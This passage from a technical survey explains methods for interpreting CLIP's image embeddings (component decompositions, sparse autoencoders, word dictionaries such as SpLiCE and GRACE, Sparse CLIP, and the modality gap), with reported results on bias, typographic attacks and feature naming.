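The method relies on CLIP's image embedding being a simple sum of terms, and on CLIP's text encoder to label those terms. Many vision transformers merge patches or restrict attention to small windows, which complicates the sum, and most have no text encoder. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) addressed both problems in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*. Their program works backwards from the output through the network's recorded computation, splitting each linear step into its summands and stopping at nonlinear ones. They then trained a linear map for each component so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's embedding of the same picture. The training keeps each map close to a rotation, because a map that stretched some directions more than others could make a minor feature of a component look like its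 main one.

The resulting labels are rough. DeiT, one of the models they studied, has its own directions for the ImageNet classes, which can be used to list the top ten classes for each component separately from CLIP. On average, only 18.5% of the labels obtained through CLIP matched that list exactly, compared with 8% when all components shared a single map.

They also found no one-to-one match between components and features. In models trained on ImageNet, many components encoded the same feature. In the larger models Swin and MaxViT, single components did not respond strongly to any particular feature, but combinations of them encoded features well. So they scored every pairing of a component with a feature instead of naming each component. For "location", they embedded words such as "beach", "forest" and "city", and measured how closely each component's contribution followed the whole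 representation within the space those words span.

For Waterbirds, Balasubramanian and colleagues mean-ablated the ten components that scored high for location but not for birds. CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose from 0.507 to 0.744, and its average over the groups from 0.727 to 0.790. The other five models also improved, from DINO (0.800 to 0.911) to DINOv2 (0.967 to 0.978), which had little room to improve. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the team rebuilt the dataset to exclude backgrounds that already contained birds. But unlike in the earlier work, nobody had to read lists of descriptions to decide which heads were about location.

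### One head, several concepts

The Reliable AI Lab at the University of Maryland, which did this work, acknowledges its main weakness, which is that a component encodes many concepts jointly, so it is difficult to ablate one without affecting the others. If a head contributes both "water" and "long bill" to the embedding of a heron, mean-ablation replaces the head's whole vector and removes both, even though only the water was unwanted. Testing on Waterbirds would reveal this damage if the bill mattered much for telling the two kinds of bird apart, but would not reveal damage to concepts unrelated to birds. The lab suggests looking for a subspace within each component that encodes one concept, and removing only that.

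Direct contributions also miss computation that spans several layers. A neuron in a middle layer may detect snow but add almost nothing to the output directly, while later heads copy its signal to the class token. The sum then attributes "snow" entirely to those heads. Ablating a head's direct contribution has a similar limitation, since it doesn't remove what that head passed to later layers.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, followed this route one step further back. A neuron here is one coordinate inside an MLP. Its second-order effect is everything it contributes to the output by way of the later attention heads:

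$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\,P\,W^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$$

where p is the neuron's activation at token i and w is the direction it writes in. The more obvious approach is to switch a neuron off and see how the output changes, which captures its effect along every route. But CLIP stores information redundantly, and other neurons make up for the loss. When the team ablated one layer of a small CLIP model in this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 52.3%. When they ablated only the second-order effects of the same layer, with no chance for the rest of the network to compensate, it fell to 29.6%.

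Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. The team could replace each neuron's effect with a single direction, scaled differently for each image, with almost no loss of classification accuracy. In the layer they examined most closely, that direction explained only 48% of the variation in the effect, so accuracy evidently depends little on the rest. They then wrote each direction as a short sum of text embeddings. For one neuron, the texts were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet".

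Neurons are much smaller units than heads, but they are still polysemantic. Gandelsman and colleagues used this to test their labels. If the same neuron serves two unrelated concepts, adding one of them to a picture should push CLIP towards the other. Many of the pictures they generated this way fooled the model, which is good evidence that the overlaps are real. The method leaves out longer routes, such as a neuron that affects a later neuron, which in turn affects a head.

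### Neuron-head pairs

If a head serves several concepts and so does a neuron, perhaps the combination of one neuron with one head is more specific. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, tried this on the versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a convolutional network. In these models a ReLU follows every addition, so the output is no longer a simple sum over layers. Only the last step, in which attention heads pool the final layer's neurons into an embedding, can be split up exactly. The contribution of neuron n through head h is

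$$r^{n,h}(I)=\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i^h(I)\,z_i^n(I)\Big)W^{n,h}$$

with zₙ the neuron's activation at each position and W a fixed vector for the pair.

They report that a single direction is enough to describe each pair. Replacing every pair's contribution with its best single direction left accuracy unchanged at 70.7%, whereas doing the same for whole neurons lowered it to 66.9%. The bracket in the formula is a number, so a pair's contribution points along the same vector whatever the image, while a neuron's total contribution mixes the vectors of all its heads. This makes the pairs convenient units, though a pair with one direction doesn't necessarily represent one concept.

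The evidence on concepts is more mixed. Keeping a fixed 20% of the neuron-head pairs and mean-ablating the rest reduced accuracy by only about 5%, so relatively few pairs account for most of the accuracy. Some pairs respond to a narrower concept than their neuron does. For example, one neuron responds to butterflies in general, and its pairing with head 21 responds most to butterflies on clothing. Bu and Gandelsman, using ChatGPT to narrow the search, found such sub-concepts for all six of the randomly chosen neurons they inspected. However, the automatic text labels did not capture these sub-concepts. The label for the clothing pair began with "butterfly", minus "roses", plus "grizzlies".

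Pairs therefore only partly address the first half of the weakness. Bu and Gandelsman say that many pairs remain polysemantic, although there are more relatively pure pairs than relatively pure neurons. Each concept also seems to be spread across many pairs. When they used pairs to outline objects in photographs, the overlap with human annotations was 26.2% with the 20,000 pairs closest to each class name, but only 20.0% with the closest 100. They also used pairs to track how common yellow cars and convertibles were in a dataset from year to year, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.71. Neither application removes a concept from CLIP, so it is still unknown whether deleting a pair would spare the other concepts that its neuron and head contribute to. Pairs don't help with concepts built up across layers, because the split covers only the last layer.

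### Attributing predictions to learned features

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, gave up on the network's own parts and used features from a sparse autoencoder trained on the final class token. They wanted to know which features a particular prediction depends on. A common shortcut is to compare a feature's direction with the text embedding, but that gives the same answer for every image, including those where the feature is barely active. Their attribution score estimates how much the similarity y between image and text would fall if feature j were switched off:

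$$R_j\approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

where aⱼ is the feature's activation. This accounts for how active the feature is and for what else is in the embedding. If the embedding already points mostly along a feature's direction, for instance, more of that feature makes the vector longer but hardly turns it, and the cosine similarity barely changes. In tests on 100 ImageNet classes, switching off features in the order of this score reduced CLIP's output faster than any of the five alternative orderings.

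They then looked for features that mattered much more to a confident prediction than they normally did for that class. They found more than 220 failure cases this way, including a construction crane that CLIP mistook for the bird and objects with misleading text on them.

In their most consequential example, they trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin lesions, to separate melanoma from harmless lesions. Two of the features that counted most towards "harmless" represented a red or pink tint in the background. When the researchers made the pictures redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on the other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier missed about twice as many melanomas, which is dangerous. This evidence doesn't depend on the features' labels, because the researchers changed the colour itself.

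They repaired the fault by adding random amounts of the red direction to the embeddings, which made redness a poor predictor of the answer, and training a new classifier on them. The same change of colour then lowered performance on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. The repair applies only to the classifier, and CLIP's embeddings still contain the tint. The approach is also limited because most of the 17,455 features they examined had low interpretability scores, and features of the final embedding don't show which heads produced them.

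### Heads that respond to text

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, combined learned features with heads. They trained a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts a layer's output from its input, on CLIP's late attention layers, and gave every head its own encoder so that each feature belongs to one head. They used these features to look for the heads behind typographic attacks. Features that respond to written text tend to activate on pictures with little else in common, and they depend on the patches where the text is. The researchers labeled heads at the extreme on either measure as text heads and left the many heads in between unlabeled.

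In the text heads, they made the class token attend to itself instead of to the patches. The table gives object accuracy averaged over five CLIP models, with heads chosen by how much they depend on text patches. The first row uses ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other rows use collections of typographic attacks.

| Test | Intact | Text heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 81.5% | 81.1% |
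| RTA-100 | 55.1% | 70.8% |
| Disentangling | 45.6% | 75.8% |
| PAINT | 55.1% | 71.6% |

This is a large recovery for a small average loss in accuracy, although with one of their settings the largest model lost 2.9 points on ordinary photographs. Liu and colleagues reduced that loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong for a picture without text. In their comparison, an earlier method that used no learned features and chose heads by their attention to text reached 66.1%, 63.7% and 70.9% on the same three collections of attacks. The features therefore helped a great deal on one collection and very little on another. None of these tests includes pictures in which the text matters, such as road signs.

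## How can a CLIP embedding be written as a short list of concepts?

Most of CLIP's heads and neurons contribute several concepts at once. Another group of methods takes an image's finished embedding, a list of 512 or 768 numbers, and rewrites it as a short sum of concepts, such as "dog" plus "snow", without examining how CLIP computed the embedding. The concepts can come from a fixed list of words or from a dictionary learned from data. Developers can also change CLIP's training so that its embeddings are sparse from the start.

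### A dictionary made of words

CLIP's text encoder gives every word a direction in the same space as images, so a list of words can serve as a dictionary of concepts. In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) took the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases from the captions in LAION, a public collection of captioned images used to train many versions of CLIP. They removed near-synonyms, and phrases whose embeddings were close to the average of their two words' embeddings.

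Their method, SpLiCE, first has to correct for the modality gap. In a test on captioned photographs, the average cosine similarity was about 0.3 between two images and between two captions, but about zero between an image and a caption. SpLiCE therefore subtracts the average image embedding from every image embedding and the average word embedding from every word embedding, then rescales the results to length 1. To check that this loses little information, Bhalla and colleagues decomposed the average image embedding and got words such as "flickr", "posed" and "pics", which apply to photographs in general.

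SpLiCE then looks for the weights w that solve

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|Cw-z\|_2^2+2\lambda\|w\|_1$$

where z is the corrected image embedding and each column of C is a corrected word embedding. This is the loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) whose dictionary is fixed in advance. There is nothing to train, but a program has to solve the problem again for every image. Setting λ to around 0.2 or 0.3 gave 5 to 20 words per image on most datasets.

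To see how the penalty shortens the list, suppose "dog" and "puppy" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, "snow" is perpendicular to both, and λ is 0.25.

| Word | Dot product with the image | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| puppy | 0.44 | 0 |
| snow | 0.40 | 0.15 |

A word gets a weight only if its dot product with the part of the image that the other words leave unexplained is greater than λ. Once "dog" has a weight of 0.25, the dot product for "puppy" falls to 0.44 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.24, just below λ. "Snow" fits the image less well than "puppy" but gets a weight because it explains a part of the image that "dog" does not. The penalty also lowers both weights by λ, which makes "snow" look weaker relative to "dog" than it is.

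SpLiCE uses only nonnegative weights because negative ones would be hard to interpret. A negative weight on "tiger", for example, doesn't describe anything in particular. Even when a word has an opposite, CLIP's embeddings of the two don't point in opposite directions. The average cosine similarity over 71 pairs of antonyms was 0.72, or 0.14 after the correction, whereas vectors pointing in opposite directions would score −1. The similarity between a word and the same word with "not" in front of it was 0.87.

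The method also assumes that the embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of the embeddings of its parts. Bhalla and colleagues tested this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image and fitting the joint embedding as a weighted sum of the separate ones. For ImageNet pictures, the weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average. But addition was only approximate, even in this easy case. The fitted sum had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the real embedding, so it accounted for about 58% of that vector's squared length.

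### What the lists contain and what they cost

For ImageNet's "curly-coated retriever" class, the SpLiCE lists combined "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog", which describes the breed well. The list for one photograph with a sign included the words on the sign, as one might expect from a model vulnerable to typographic attacks. The lists for monarch butterflies often included "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the butterfly pictures that Bhalla and colleagues checked contained purple flowers.

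However, the list describes CLIP's embedding, which may not match the picture. "Doll" was among the top seven concepts for the class "kimono", although every picture in the class showed a real person. A reader who sees "doll" in a list can't tell whether the picture contains a doll or CLIP just associates dolls with kimonos.

The weights can also reveal a bias in a whole dataset. In the training pictures of Waterbirds, "bamboo" had an average weight of 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the test pictures, where the backgrounds are more balanced, the weights were 0.010 and 0.008. Bhalla and colleagues deleted "bamboo", "hiking" and the forest words from a classifier trained on these lists. Its accuracy on waterbirds shown on land rose from 48% to 60%, and its accuracy on landbirds on land fell by one point. A person still had to read the list and decide which words described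 the background.

The loss from using short lists was measured by rebuilding each embedding from its list of 20 to 35 words and using the result to classify images without further training.

| Dataset | Original CLIP | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

The losses are small on the first two datasets and substantial on the last. With 512 words per picture, SpLiCE matched CLIP on ImageNet, but that list is no shorter than the original embedding, which has only 512 numbers. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) later found a much larger loss with another version of CLIP, whose accuracy on ImageNet fell from 61.9% to 42.9% when SpLiCE was applied. In matching pictures to captions, the correct caption ranked first for 32.3%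 of pictures, compared with 51.9% for the original embeddings.

ImageNet is difficult for SpLiCE partly because many of its classes are animals without short names, such as the red-breasted merganser. When Bhalla and colleagues added the class names to the dictionary, accuracy improved considerably.

The rebuilt embeddings are also not very close to the originals. By cosine similarity, the word dictionary often did no better than one of 15,000 random directions, although it did far better at classification. Bhalla and colleagues think the missing part is mostly "noise" without meaning, such as lighting or camera angle. That may be partly right, but the classification test can't confirm it, because it compares each image with the embeddings of class names. It therefore mainly measures the part of the image embedding that text can express, which a dictionary made of text is bound to preserve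 best.

### One mapping for all images

SpLiCE solves a separate problem for each image, so nothing makes it describe two similar images with similar words. Peirone and colleagues replaced this with a single mapping, GRACE, which they trained on many images and then applied to new ones. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the image and each word in the vocabulary.
2. Multiply each similarity by a number between 0 and 1, which a small network predicts from the image embedding. This turns down redundant words.
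3. Convert the results into positive weights w that add up to 1.
4. Add up the word embeddings with these weights, and multiply the sum by a matrix Q that is the same for every image.

GRACE doesn't try to reproduce the original embedding exactly. Its training rewards rebuilt embeddings that are closer to their own originals than to those of other images, and that preserve the similarity between each pair of images. The second goal appears in the loss as

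$$\|\tilde Z\tilde Z^{\top}-ZZ^{\top}\|_F^2$$

where the rows of Z are the original embeddings in a batch and those of Z̃ are the rebuilt ones. This sidesteps the modality gap to some extent, because a sum of word embeddings can have the right similarities to other such sums without lying where the image embeddings lie. Further terms encourage the weights to concentrate on few words, and to be similar for images in the same category.

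On ImageNet, GRACE reached 48.0%, about five points above SpLiCE and 14 points below the original CLIP. It ranked the right caption first for 41.8% of pictures. The ImageNet comparison with SpLiCE somewhat favours GRACE, which trained on ImageNet's pictures and used their class labels for the category term, whereas SpLiCE had no training. On a flower collection it had not trained on, GRACE reached 32.1%, about half of CLIP's 63.4%.

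The lists themselves improved more clearly. Peirone and colleagues also trained GRACE on videos and compared the word weights of pairs of clips, to see whether people judged clips with similar lists to be similar. The correlation with human judgements was 0.56 for GRACE and 0.51 for SpLiCE. A classifier given only the weights recognised the activity in a video better with SpLiCE, with an average precision of 86% compared with 73% for GRACE, but it needed 633 words with SpLiCE and only 28 with GRACE.

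The matrix Q improves the reconstruction, but the weights then match what people see less closely. Q is a rotation (or a reflection), so it moves all the word embeddings together and keeps the angles between them. In a comparison with a smaller vocabulary, leaving the words where CLIP puts them gave weights with a correlation of 0.54 with human judgements, but the rebuilt embeddings were poor at finding the right video. An unrestricted matrix, which can change the angles between words, improved retrieval but lowered the correlation to 0.48. The rotation came between the two, with a correlation of 0.51.

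GRACE also spreads a concept over more words. In one test, Peirone and colleagues deleted a word from a video's list and measured how similar the video remained to another video. The similarity barely changed with GRACE but fell sharply with SpLiCE. They consider this an advantage of GRACE because one wrongly detected word does less harm, but it also makes a concept harder to remove, since the other words evidently still express it.

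### Learning the dictionary

In 2024, several researchers trained SAEs on CLIP's image encoder instead of choosing the directions in advance. Joseph and colleagues credit Hugo Fry and Gytis Daujotas with early versions, and Daujotas also used such features to change the output of a diffusion model. The features had no names, and a single image could activate a great many of them. Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse CLIP* that one of Daujotas's SAEs activated more than 10,000 features for one picture.

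*Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simple way to name the features. The method first trains an SAE on CLIP's image embeddings without any words. Each feature j has a direction dⱼ in the space that images and text share, so a program can compare it with the embedding g(v) of every word v in a vocabulary and choose the closest:

$$\mathrm{name}(j)=\arg\max_{v}\ \cos\big(d_j,\,g(v)\big)$$

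SpLiCE uses each word's embedding as a direction. Here the direction comes from the images and the word only labels it, so a poor label doesn't harm the reconstruction.

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same naming method with a new kind of SAE. Where a TopK SAE has one fixed k, their Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from the nested Russian dolls, trains with many values of k at once. For each image it ranks the features by activation and rebuilds the embedding several times, with the 2 strongest features, the 4 strongest, the 8 strongest, and so on. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

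$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{h}\alpha_i\,\|x-\hat x_i\|_2^2$$

Every reconstruction uses the two strongest features, but only the last few use the thousandth strongest. The SAE therefore does best when its strongest features give a good approximation on their own and the weaker ones add detail. One version weights all the reconstruction errors equally, and another gives more weight to errors from reconstructions that use few features. After training, the user can keep as many features as the task requires.

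Zaigrajew and colleagues call the result a hierarchy from coarse concepts to fine ones. In their main test, the reconstruction keeps improving as they add features in order of strength, while a TopK SAE trained with 32 features soon stops improving. Because the test ranks features by strength, it doesn't show that the strong features stand for general concepts such as "animal" and the weaker ones for particular breeds.

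The headline result is a cosine similarity of 0.99 at a sparsity of 80%, meaning that the rebuilt embedding points in almost exactly the same direction as the original while 80% of the features are inactive for a typical image. In the version that favours short lists, 82.9% of 6,144 features were inactive, which leaves about 1,050 active ones. The original embedding has 768 numbers, so the "sparse" description is longer than the vector it describes. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute the low activations to reconstruction rather than meaning, so a reader could ignore most of them, but the 0.99 similarity applies to the full set. A TopK SAE trained with 64 active features left 17% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.7% for the Matryoshka SAE.

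Naming the features was harder than reconstructing the embeddings. By the paper's criteria, 140 of the 6,144 features (about 2%) matched a concept in the vocabulary. The "smile" feature is a clear success, since the images and captions that activated it most were about smiling. The unmatched features may still be meaningful, but the method can't identify what they represent.

The named features do allow some useful experiments. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained a classifier to tell women from men in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. Strengthening "bearded" or "glasses" in an embedding shifted the prediction towards "man", and strengthening "blonde" shifted it towards "woman". In another test, they strengthened "germany" in the embedding of a picture of an Irish police car, and a German police car moved up to second place among the most similar images. This required raising the feature's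 activation from 0.3 to at least 20, far above what most features reach in real pictures, so the test shows an effect the feature can have, but not how CLIP normally uses it.

### Suppressing features inside the encoder

Changing the finished embedding can't affect the computation that produced it. Besides strengthening features, Joseph and colleagues suppressed some of them inside the image encoder and let the remaining layers run. They chose the features by comparing images that contain an unwanted attribute with images that don't. A feature was suppressed if its average activation was higher on the first set by more than a threshold τ:

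$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_A}[f_j(x)]>\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\bar A}}[f_j(x)]+\tau$$

This requires labelled images but no names for the features.

In CelebA, suppressing features for blond hair, which CLIP associates with women, raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1% and slightly raised overall accuracy. In Waterbirds, suppressing features for the background raised worst-group accuracy only from 22.4% to 24.6%. These are the best results from twelve layers, with the best of several SAEs already chosen for each layer, so the two-point gain on Waterbirds is weak evidence. Allowing losses of up to 4% in the other groups raised worst-group accuracy to 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds.

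For typographic attacks, they wrote misleading words on photographs and looked for features in the last layer that became more active. They added features with similar directions to this set and suppressed them all. They mainly compared this approach with Defense-Prefix, which leaves the image encoder unchanged and inserts a learned token before the class name in the text. The table gives accuracy on three collections of attacks.

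| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Suppressed features | 72% | 67% | 79% |
| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

On its own, Joseph and colleagues' method beat Defense-Prefix only on PAINT, and by one point, although they claim state-of-the-art performance. The large gain on the third collection and the further gain from combining the two defences are better evidence that the features carry written text. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. The set contained 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, so what a person would call one concept, written text, took up hundreds of entries in the SAE's list.

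### Building sparsity into training

SpLiCE and the SAEs both start from a trained model and lose some accuracy when they convert its embeddings into concepts. Many researchers assumed that training a model to be sparse would reduce accuracy even more. Qin and colleagues tested this by training CLIP from scratch with a much wider embedding and a ReLU at the end, so that no number in the embedding can be negative. They kept the contrastive loss and needed no decoder.

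The ReLU rules out most of the rotations that leave ordinary CLIP's coordinates without a fixed meaning, because those rotations would make some coordinates negative. It also prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling in a dot product, so two embeddings can have zero similarity only if they share no active features. The contrastive loss pushes down the similarity of mismatched pairs, which encourages the model to use different features for different content.

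In small experiments, widening the embedding improved accuracy only with the ReLU, and using the ReLU without widening reduced accuracy. Forcing sparsity directly, with an L1 penalty or TopK, also gave lower accuracy. Qin and colleagues suggest that these methods restrict the model too early, whereas the ReLU lets sparsity develop gradually.

They then trained larger models on 2.2 billion image–text pairs, with 55,296 coordinates instead of 768. They controlled the sparsity by adjusting a cap on how strongly the loss magnifies differences in similarity, though they can't fully explain why this works. They trained two sparse models, in which 0.66% and 0.47% of the coordinates are active on average, or a few hundred per image.

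| Test | Dense CLIP | 0.66% active | 0.47% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six general classification sets, average | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet alone | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
| Six fine-grained sets, average | 80.4% | 81.0% | 79.9% |
| Right image first for a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Right caption first for an image | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |

The averages are good evidence that sparse training need not make CLIP worse at classification, but the last two rows suggest a trade-off elsewhere. Caption matching got worse with sparsity, and the sparsest model lost almost six points on the last test. Qin and colleagues suspect that their models concentrate on the main subject of a picture, while captions often mention several things. Leaving out secondary objects is a serious limitation for anyone who wants a description of the whole picture. The wider embedding also makes the image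 encoder 14% larger, and the researchers acknowledge that the extra parameters could explain some of the gains.

The features are somewhat easier to interpret, as measured by how similar the images that activate the same feature are to one another. The sparsest model scored 0.559 on ImageNet, compared with 0.519 for an SAE from the Prisma library and 0.485 for the dataset as a whole. Naming the features is easier, because most of them respond to both images and text. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and named each feature after the words that activated it most. One feature responds to British banknotes, buildings and food, and the words that activate it are mostly city names.

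They also saved copies of the model during training and followed individual features. One first responded to red fruits and various creatures, then narrowed to rose hips, and finally responded to both dog roses and their hips. Another went from "goatee" to Ryan Gosling to David Beckham. So a feature's meaning can change completely during training even when its position in the embedding is stable.

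As a demonstration, they connected the sparsest model to the language model Llama 3.1 8B and changed features before Llama received them. Changing one or two features was enough to make Llama describe a dog in a picture as a cat. Strong changes to more features often produced abnormally long answers.

Sparse CLIP is a new model, so its features can't explain the dense CLIP models already in use. Qin and colleagues say that what they learn from it doesn't transfer directly to those models.

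### Words or learned features?

Bhalla and colleagues compared a dictionary of words with one learned from images, each with 15,000 entries. The word dictionary did much better at classification with short lists. The learned dictionary was slightly better at finding the image that matches a caption once the lists had more than 30 entries. Words therefore seem better when a person has to read the list and the question is about something with a common name, such as whether a dataset of women contains too much swimwear.

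A missing name is easy to add if somebody knows what is missing, as with the bird species in ImageNet, but it is harder to notice when a list contains "lemon" instead of "yellow". SpLiCE's lists consist mostly of nouns, and Bhalla and colleagues suspect this is because one noun can replace an adjective and another noun. The penalty favors such substitutions, so searching the lists for "yellow" could miss lemons.

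Learned features can represent concepts that nobody thought to include. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, could test the reddish tint in the melanoma pictures without an exact name for it. Testing a feature this way takes far more work than reading a word, and with 98% of a dictionary unnamed, somebody has to decide which features to test.

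## Do images and text share the same concept directions?

Naming an image feature after the closest word only works if CLIP encodes a concept in roughly the same direction for images and text. SpLiCE makes the same assumption after subtracting the average image embedding and the average word embedding. Experiments with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) suggest a concept's image and text directions are often related but not identical.

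### The modality gap

*Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) named the modality gap, the separation between image and text embeddings, and traced it to two causes. A randomly initialised network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, so CLIP's two encoders start with separate cones. Contrastive training then keeps the cones apart, at a distance that depends on the temperature, a setting for how strongly the loss magnifies differences in similarity.

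Other researchers disagree about the cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation without the separate cones or the other suspected causes, where the gap was still there at the end of training. This points to the contrastive loss itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including insufficient training, mismatched pairs and biased training data, and notes that most of these explanations had been checked only on small numbers of pairs. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that the gap remains common in CLIP-type models.

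Closing the gap after training doesn't reliably help. Researchers have tried shifting all the embeddings of one modality towards the other, and deleting the few dimensions that separate them most. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* reports that both methods can worsen performance on downstream tasks.

For decomposition, it matters what kind of gap this is. Suppose an image and its caption contain the same concepts with strengths zᵢ. Their embeddings x and y are then

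$$x=g_{img}+\sum_i z_i\,\phi_i,\qquad y=g_{txt}+\sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

where φᵢ is the direction of concept i in images, ψᵢ is its direction in text, and the two g terms are constant offsets. If φᵢ and ψᵢ are the same for every concept, subtracting the averages removes the gap and one dictionary can serve both modalities. If "dog" has one direction in images and another in text, no constant shift can bring them together.

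### Features that respond to one modality

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on a mixture of image and caption embeddings from CLIP and three other models, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. The 600,000 embeddings came from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. They gave each feature a modality score, the share of its average activation that comes from images:

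$$s_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{img}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{img}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{txt}[z_i]}$$

A score of 1 means that a feature is active only for images, and 0 means only for text. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and those features accounted for almost all of the activation. A photograph of a banana and the caption "a banana" therefore activate largely different features. Researchers call this modality split.

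One possible reason is that these features only encode whether the input is a picture or a text. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues used each feature's direction on its own to classify embeddings as image or text. Many of the most active features did this almost perfectly, but many others, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, did little better than guessing.

A feature can be active only for images even when its direction barely distinguishes images from text. They attribute this to the step in which the SAE keeps only the highest-scoring features. Suppose a "dog" feature scores 0.30 both for photographs of dogs and for captions about them. If the other features' scores put the cutoff at 0.25 for the photographs and 0.35 for the captions, the feature is active only for the photographs. If this explanation is right, some of the split between images and text comes from the SAE and not from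 CLIP.

Features for different modalities can still be related. The team measured this with a bridge score for each pair of features:

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{img}\,z_j^{txt}\big]\cdot\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

The first factor is high when feature i is active for an image and feature j for its caption, and the second is high when the two features' directions d are similar. An image feature for surfboards scored high with a cluster of caption features that describe surfing scenes in different ways. These links help explain how CLIP can match an image to its caption even though the SAE gives them almost no features in common. The first factor isn't corrected for how common the features are, so two very common features can score high even if they are barely related.

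### Training one dictionary for both modalities

Modality split is a practical problem for anyone who wants to find a concept in captions and then change it in images. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, addressed it by training an SAE on matching pairs and penalising it for using different features for the two halves of a pair. If z is the code (the list of feature activations) for the image and w is the code for its caption, the loss is

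$$L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\|y-\hat y\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}$$

If the image activates one feature at strength 1 and the caption activates a different one at strength 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. If both activate the same feature, it is √2 ≈ 1.41, so sharing a feature lowers the penalty. Images and text use the same encoder and decoder matrices but have separate offsets, which can account for a constant difference between them. During training, the program also disables a random 20% of the features for both the image and its caption, leaving the same features available to each.

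They also prove that any split dictionary can be turned into one in which every matching pair shares at least some activation. This guarantee is limited because the construction can add a new feature for every pair in the data, and the shared activation may be tiny.

The experiments are more persuasive. For SigLIP2, the number of features active for at least one image and at least one caption rose from 3,206 to 6,972 out of 12,288, and the number never active fell from 5,258 to 1,875. This count is lenient, since it includes a feature that responds to a dog in one photograph and a train in one caption. A stricter test is to classify images by comparing their codes with the codes of the class names, which can't work if images and text share no features. The results for CLIP are below. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small images in 10 and 100 classes.

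| Vectors compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes from a TopK SAE | 65.7% | 41.8% | 30.3% |
| Codes with the group penalty | 80.8% | 52.6% | 35.4% |
| Codes with the penalty and masking | 84.2% | 55.4% | 37.3% |
| CLIP's own embeddings | 91.6% | 68.7% | 68.6% |

The shared codes recover much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10 but little of it on ImageNet, which has many more classes.

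The new SAE's features were also easier to name. Kaushik and colleagues trained a classifier for blonde hair in celebrity portraits and listed the features that contributed most to it, naming each after the closest word embedding. The list included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron" with the standard SAE, but "blond girl" and "blonde woman" with the new one. The second list also showed that the classifier had linked hair colour to gender.

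Most features in Qin and colleagues' Sparse CLIP respond to both images and text, so a dictionary doesn't have to split into image features and text features. However, that model learned its features and embeddings together.

### One concept, two directions

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing a shared code does not fix the underlying problem. If CLIP encodes "baseball" in different directions for images and for text, one feature can't represent both accurately. They call this difference cross-modal feature heterogeneity.

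They looked for it in four models, CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, using MS-COCO:

1. Train one SAE on the image embeddings and a separate one on the caption embeddings.
2. Run matching images and captions through the two SAEs, and compute the correlation between the activations of every image feature and every text feature.
3. Treat a high correlation as a sign that the two features stand for the same concept.
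4. Measure the cosine distance between their directions, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

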